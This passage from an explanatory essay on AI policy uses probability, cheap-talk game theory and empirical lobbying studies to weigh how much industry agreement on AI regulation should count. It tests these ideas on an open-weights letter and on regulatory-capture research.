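Dogwood's support barely matters because Dogwood would probably have supported the law anyway. Its refusal would matter much more, since Dogwood would be turning down a profit. The lawmaker's initial estimate also matters. If the lawmaker had thought the law only 10 percent likely to be good, Birch's support would raise that to 31 percent, still well short of a reason to vote for it.

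Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real company, but a lawmaker can often tell whether a firm would gain or lose from a bill, and can check how the firm responded to earlier bills that would have affected it the same way. That is enough to judge whose support should count for more.

### Why 270 signatures may count as two

Signatures add less and less if the signatories have the same reasons for signing. If 25 thermometers hang in the same sunny window, they will all read too high, and hanging up more will not correct the error. Statisticians estimate how many independent measurements a group of similar ones is worth with this formula:

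**effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Here *n* is the number of signatures, and *r* is the correlation between any two signatories' judgements, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The open-weights letter had 25 signatories on its first day and eventually about 270.

| Correlation (r) | 25 signatures count as | 270 signatures count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 270 |
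| 0.1 | 7.4 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, the 245 or so companies that signed later added less than a tenth of one independent signature. However long the list gets, it counts for at most 1 ÷ *r* independent signatures, which is 2 in this case.

Ignoring the overlap would make the lawmaker far too confident. If each of the first 25 signatories had Dogwood's likelihood ratio of 1.125, treating them as independent would raise the lawmaker's probability from 50 to 95 percent. Counting them as 1.9 independent signatures would raise it to 56 percent.

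The formula is designed for averages of measurements and fits yes-or-no signatures only roughly. The correlation between AI companies' views is also unknown and must differ from pair to pair. Two start-ups that build products on open models probably have similar views, while Nvidia and OpenAI have less in common. A lawmaker should therefore look for the two or three supporters with the least in common and pay little attention to the total number of supporters.

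### What interested experts reveal

Companies also choose what to tell lawmakers, and game theorists have studied how much lawmakers can believe. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an expert who knows the facts, has an interest in the decision and can say anything without penalty. Suppose a legislator is setting the strictness of a drone law from 0 to 100 and wants it to match the danger, which is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. Alder, another of the drone makers, knows the danger but always wants a law 10 points weaker. If the legislator believed whatever number Alder gave, Alder would understate the danger by 10. The legislator would learn to add 10, Alder would then understate it by 20, and before long the legislator could learn nothing from Alder's numbers.

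The legislator can still believe Alder if it says only whether the danger is above or below 70. If Alder says above, the legislator picks 85, the middle of the upper range. If Alder says below, the legislator picks 35, the middle of the lower range. When the danger is exactly 70, Alder wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from 85 and 35. Above that point it prefers 85 and below it 35, so it has no reason to lie. If Alder wanted a law at least 25 points weaker than the legislator wanted, the legislator could not believe even this statement. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, who give lobbyists as an example of biased experts, summarise the general result that, on a single question, costless talk is informative only if the expert's incentive to exaggerate is not too large.

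Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second expert, who knows the same facts and hears the first one's advice before speaking. If both want to push the decision in the same direction, the legislator learns no more from the two of them than from the less biased one alone. So if Birch wants a law 20 points weaker, the legislator learns nothing from its agreement with Alder. But if the legislator hears from Alder and a pilots' union that wants a stricter law, their combined advice is better than either's alone, unless both are extremists. In the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan found that experts with opposite interests may reveal everything if they can rebut each other in a longer debate. This is a good argument for hearings at which opponents answer one another.

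In theory, two experts with the same bias might also tell the whole truth if they report at the same time, because either could contradict the other. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) shows that this fails if there is even a tiny chance that an expert makes an honest mistake.

Battaglini's main result is that when a decision involves two issues and two experts have biases that point in different directions, a legislator can in principle learn everything from them. The published version, Battaglini (2002), adds that this is possible however large the conflict of interest. When Congress debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, carmakers talked mostly about jobs and environmentalists about health, and Congress learned a good deal from both despite their biases. Suppose an AI bill has to settle how strict safety tests should be and how much computing power the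 government should buy for start-ups. If a chip maker wants the government to buy too much computing power but has no stake in the tests, and a developer wants weak tests but has no stake in the computing power, the legislator can trust the chip maker about the tests and the developer about the computing power.

Few real firms are so indifferent. Nvidia, for instance, would lose sales if strict tests slowed AI development. The proof only requires the two firms' biases to lie along different lines, but the legislator may then have to ask about awkward combinations of the two issues.

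These models also assume that the legislator knows each expert's bias. Thordal-Le Quement, in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, studied a decision maker who cannot tell biased experts from unbiased ones and pays for each consultation. A biased expert then has reason to imitate an unbiased one so that the decision maker stops consulting others, and having more experts available can leave the decision maker worse off. The models also assume that the experts know the truth, but AI developers often don't know how dangerous their next model will be, and firms with opposite interests can miss the same risks.

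#### How a joint position can hide evidence

Companies that agree on a position may also agree to withhold unfavourable evidence. Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, modelled two groups that can lobby separately for their own proposals or jointly for one. In one of Dodyk's illustrations, a proposal has a 25 percent chance of being good, and the policymaker's alternative has a 50 percent chance. A favourable study raises the proposal's chance to 60 percent, an unfavourable one lowers it to 10 percent, and one of each leaves it at 33 percent. If the groups lobbied jointly and got one result of each kind, they would publish only the favourable one. The policymaker could not tell whether the other study was unfavourable or had never been done. Allowing for both possibilities, the policymaker would put the proposal's chance at about 51 percent and adopt it. If the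 groups had lobbied separately, competition would have forced them to reveal what they found.

In Dodyk's model, a single favourable study is not enough to win when the policymaker has a strong alternative, so the groups form a coalition to combine their evidence, and the policymaker benefits. Under this model, an industry's joint position therefore deserves the most suspicion when the policymaker has no good alternative, which is often the case with a new technology.

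### Whether diverse coalitions win more often

Political scientists have examined whether officials respond to coalitions of different kinds of groups. According to Dodyk's review, the first studies found that lobbying in a coalition made no difference to success or was associated with less success. Later studies found that the effect depended on the coalition. Nelson and Yackee reported in 2012 that coalitions influenced American federal agencies when their members agreed and could supply technical information.

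In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that combined different kinds of groups, such as businesses and charities, got what they wanted more often than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less often on issues that attracted little. Junk's explanation is that officials worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure helps unlike partners work together.

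LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* describes Geoff Lorenz's study of more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes, especially when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. Other things being equal, large coalitions did worse than smaller ones, and their members' campaign donations made no measurable difference. Lorenz gave the example of the 2017 tax cuts, which passed even though the bill had more opponents than supporters, because the opponents represented a narrower range of interests.

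Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined joint comments on nearly 350 proposed federal rules and found that agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with many kinds of organisation, but not those of business-dominated coalitions. Haeder and Yackee studied the White House's review of regulations before they take effect. They expected lobbying to work best when groups agreed, and tested this on more than 1,500 regulations. In their summary for LSE (2015), they reported that lobbying by businesses in particular was associated with larger changes to the final rule.

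All these studies measure whether a coalition got its way, without assessing the merits of its position. Lorenz argued that committee chairs use diversity as a sign that a bill can pass, because a varied coalition has contacts in many legislators' districts. A harmful bill with equally varied supporters would look just as likely to pass. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that congressional staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility and paying less attention to the content of its claims. If so, a coalition with a poor argument could win because of who its members are.

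Diversity of industry can also be misleading, because companies that use AI in their products all want it to be cheap, whatever industry they are in. The signatories of the open-weights letter include Comcast, DoorDash, Siemens and Spotify, which hardly compete with one another but may have more in common on open models than two AI developers do.

### Evidence of capture in AI policy

A government that defers too much to industry agreement risks regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. The definition covers both rules that are too weak and rules that keep out competitors. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups about how companies influence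 American policy.

In Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews about industry influence on AI policy, agenda-setting came up most often (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13) and industry influence over academic research (10). An expert at a technical research organisation said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", since governments often defer to it. Trade associations can create an impression of consensus by speaking for a whole industry, although their larger members may have more say in what they lobby for. Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

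Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said regulatory barriers to entry meant little when training a model cost billions of dollars. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews are good evidence of how experienced observers thought influence worked in early 2024, but weak evidence of how often it succeeded.

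In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted methods of influence into 27 types and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their count cannot show how common capture is, which they say they did not try to measure. They took 25 of the articles from their own collection on the subject, and lobbying appeared in 40 percent of these but in only 3 percent of the other 75, which came from Reuters. The methods were also difficult to classify. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their answers, they agreed completely on 21 articles and on nothing in 35.

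*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal notices about AI. Universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length, and universities cited research about eight times as often. Companies therefore did not appear to be overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, possibly because firms leave legal arguments to them. The paper concluded that there was little sign of capture through public comments alone, though companies can also use lobbying, the media and testimony. Companies may cite little because their knowledge is unpublished, but officials cannot easily check such knowledge.

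The risk that industry will capture regulators does not settle whether to regulate AI more or less. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats it as a reason for caution, since lawmakers who hurry to control AI must rely for expertise on dominant companies with a stake in the result. Wei and colleagues address the same problem by recommending more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, and access for outside groups before officials draft a proposal.

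### How long agreement is likely to last

Suppose that a joint testing body needs all four of its members, and that each has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year, whatever the others do. The probability that all four remain after one year is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. After three years it is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. Although each member seems reliable, the body probably won't survive a three-year wait for a law.

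Ten percent may be too pessimistic. The Global Climate Coalition lost about 5 percent of its members each year, even during its decline. At that rate, four firms would have a 54 percent chance of staying together for three years.

But members of the same industry rarely leave a coalition independently. A new president, a court ruling or a market leader's departure can prompt all of them to leave at once, as GM's withdrawal from the case against California did. The table compares independent exits with the extreme case in which all four members leave together or not at all. In both cases, each member has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year.

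| After three years | Independent exits | Joint exits |
|---|---|---|
| All four remain | 28% | 73% |
| At least three remain | 70% | 73% |
| At least two remain | 94% | 73% |
| None remain | 0.5% | 27% |

Correlated exits make it more likely that the whole group survives, but they also make total collapse a serious possibility rather than a remote one. The correlation helps a lawmaker who needs three or all four members to stay, but hurts one who needs only two. Some AI companies have increased the correlation by reserving the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor does. One member's exit can also give others more reason to stay, as it did for Dogwood's smaller rivals when Dogwood grew and left the drone makers' association.

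### Five tests, tried on the open-weights letter

A legislator can test industry agreement with a few letters and phone calls, starting by asking each company about a drafted text. For example, the signatories of the open-weights letter opposed "premature restrictions" without defining them. A legislator could send each of them a clause such as "No developer may publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until an independent tester has examined it", and ask whether the company supports it, opposes it or would support it with a specific change. Far fewer companies would probably support the clause than signed the letter, but ten that did would be more useful to the legislator than 270 that opposed an undefined set of restrictions.

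The lawmaker should then look for firms that are speaking against their own interest. Most signatories sell chips or computing services, or build products on other firms' models, so they gain from open models and would be about as likely to sign a bad letter as a good one. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, seems to be an exception, but it signed only after others had, when refusing would have attracted criticism. If that pressure made it 90 percent likely to sign a good letter and 70 percent likely to sign a bad one, its signature would raise a lawmaker's confidence that the letter is good only from 50 to 56 percent.

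The best evidence for the signatories' central demand may come from Anthropic, which did not sign. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models even though he conceded that it would shield American AI companies from competition. This evidence is only moderately strong, because restrictions might also have slowed the adoption of AI. It also supports only the narrow claim that governments should not ban open models, and Anthropic rejected the broader claim that openness tends to favour safety.

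Next, the lawmaker can compare what companies say with what they pay for. Lobbying reports do not include companies' positions, so the lawmaker has to ask which trade associations the company funds, what those associations have said about the clause, and whether the company objected. Google, for example, has proposed audits while belonging to an association that opposes them. Andreessen Horowitz's signature on the open-weights letter is consistent with its two founders' donations to Leading the Future, the super PAC that favours lighter regulation. This suggests that the firm means what it signed, though not that the policy is right.

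Lawmakers should also ask who did not sign and why. Several signatories, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell protection against cyberattacks. They are well placed to judge the claim that defenders need open models, though they may also want cheap models for their own products. But no major drug company or public health body signed, and Amodei's main counterexample came from biology. The signatures therefore support the claim much better for computer security than for biology. Lawmakers could ask vaccine makers and health agencies for their views before relying on the claim.

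The last precaution is to write rules that still work after a company leaves the coalition. The signatories asked the government to invest in shared data sets, tools and evaluation methods. If Congress relied on four companies to supply these voluntarily and needed all four, the project would have a 28 percent chance of lasting three years, by the earlier calculation. If any two were enough, the chance would be 94 percent, or 73 percent if the companies all stayed or left together. Congress could instead pay for the project itself or charge every large developer a compulsory fee. Likewise, under a safety rule, no company's duties should end because a competitor has stopped complying.

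### The case for taking agreement seriously

A lawmaker can also discount industry agreement too heavily. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, because regulators lack technical expertise and cannot see inside AI companies. One of their interviewees recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government cybercrime specialists. Their testimony mixed helpful information with points that suited the company, and a legislator who ignored it would have missed the helpful information.

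Much of what companies know is easier to check than their opinions. If four developers agree that a safety test takes six weeks, officials can run the test or ask the people who run it. The theory of cheap talk applies to claims that nobody can verify, so a lawmaker can give a technical claim more weight if it comes with data. Companies are more likely to supply the data if they believe officials will read it.

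Industry agreement also helps to pass laws and keep them in force. For example, Philip Morris, which had helped negotiate the 2009 tobacco law, did not join its rivals' lawsuit against the law's marketing restrictions. Committee chairs may be right to prefer a bill that can pass to a better one that would fail, and a legislator may reasonably accept a somewhat weaker rule in return for companies' cooperation. But this is a political judgement, and the companies' support should not also count as evidence that the rule is good.

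A firm that supports a law out of self-interest can also be right. Dogwood's likelihood ratio was small but above 1, so its support was slight evidence for the law. A firm's support counts against a rule only if the firm is more likely to support a bad rule than a good one. Suppose Dogwood would back a licensing law with a probability of 0.9 if the law mainly kept out competitors, and 0.6 if it mainly prevented accidents. Its support should then lower a lawmaker's confidence that the law mainly prevents accidents from 50 to 40 percent. To make that case, a critic has to show which clauses keep competitors out, not just that Dogwood would make money. Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some companies that accused others of capture, since the accusation often served their own interests.

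A company's opposition to a policy deserves the same scrutiny as its support. A lawmaker who dismisses Anthropic's support for evaluators as self-interest but accepts Google's objections as expertise is choosing which company to believe without holding both to the same standard.

The weight that industry agreement deserves depends partly on what other evidence lawmakers have. When DuPont called for an end to CFCs in 1988, it expected to profit from substitutes, but governments did not need to trust its motives because scientists had already measured the loss of ozone. Officials have much less independent evidence about the most powerful AI models, so they will depend more on what developers tell them until governments can test those models themselves.
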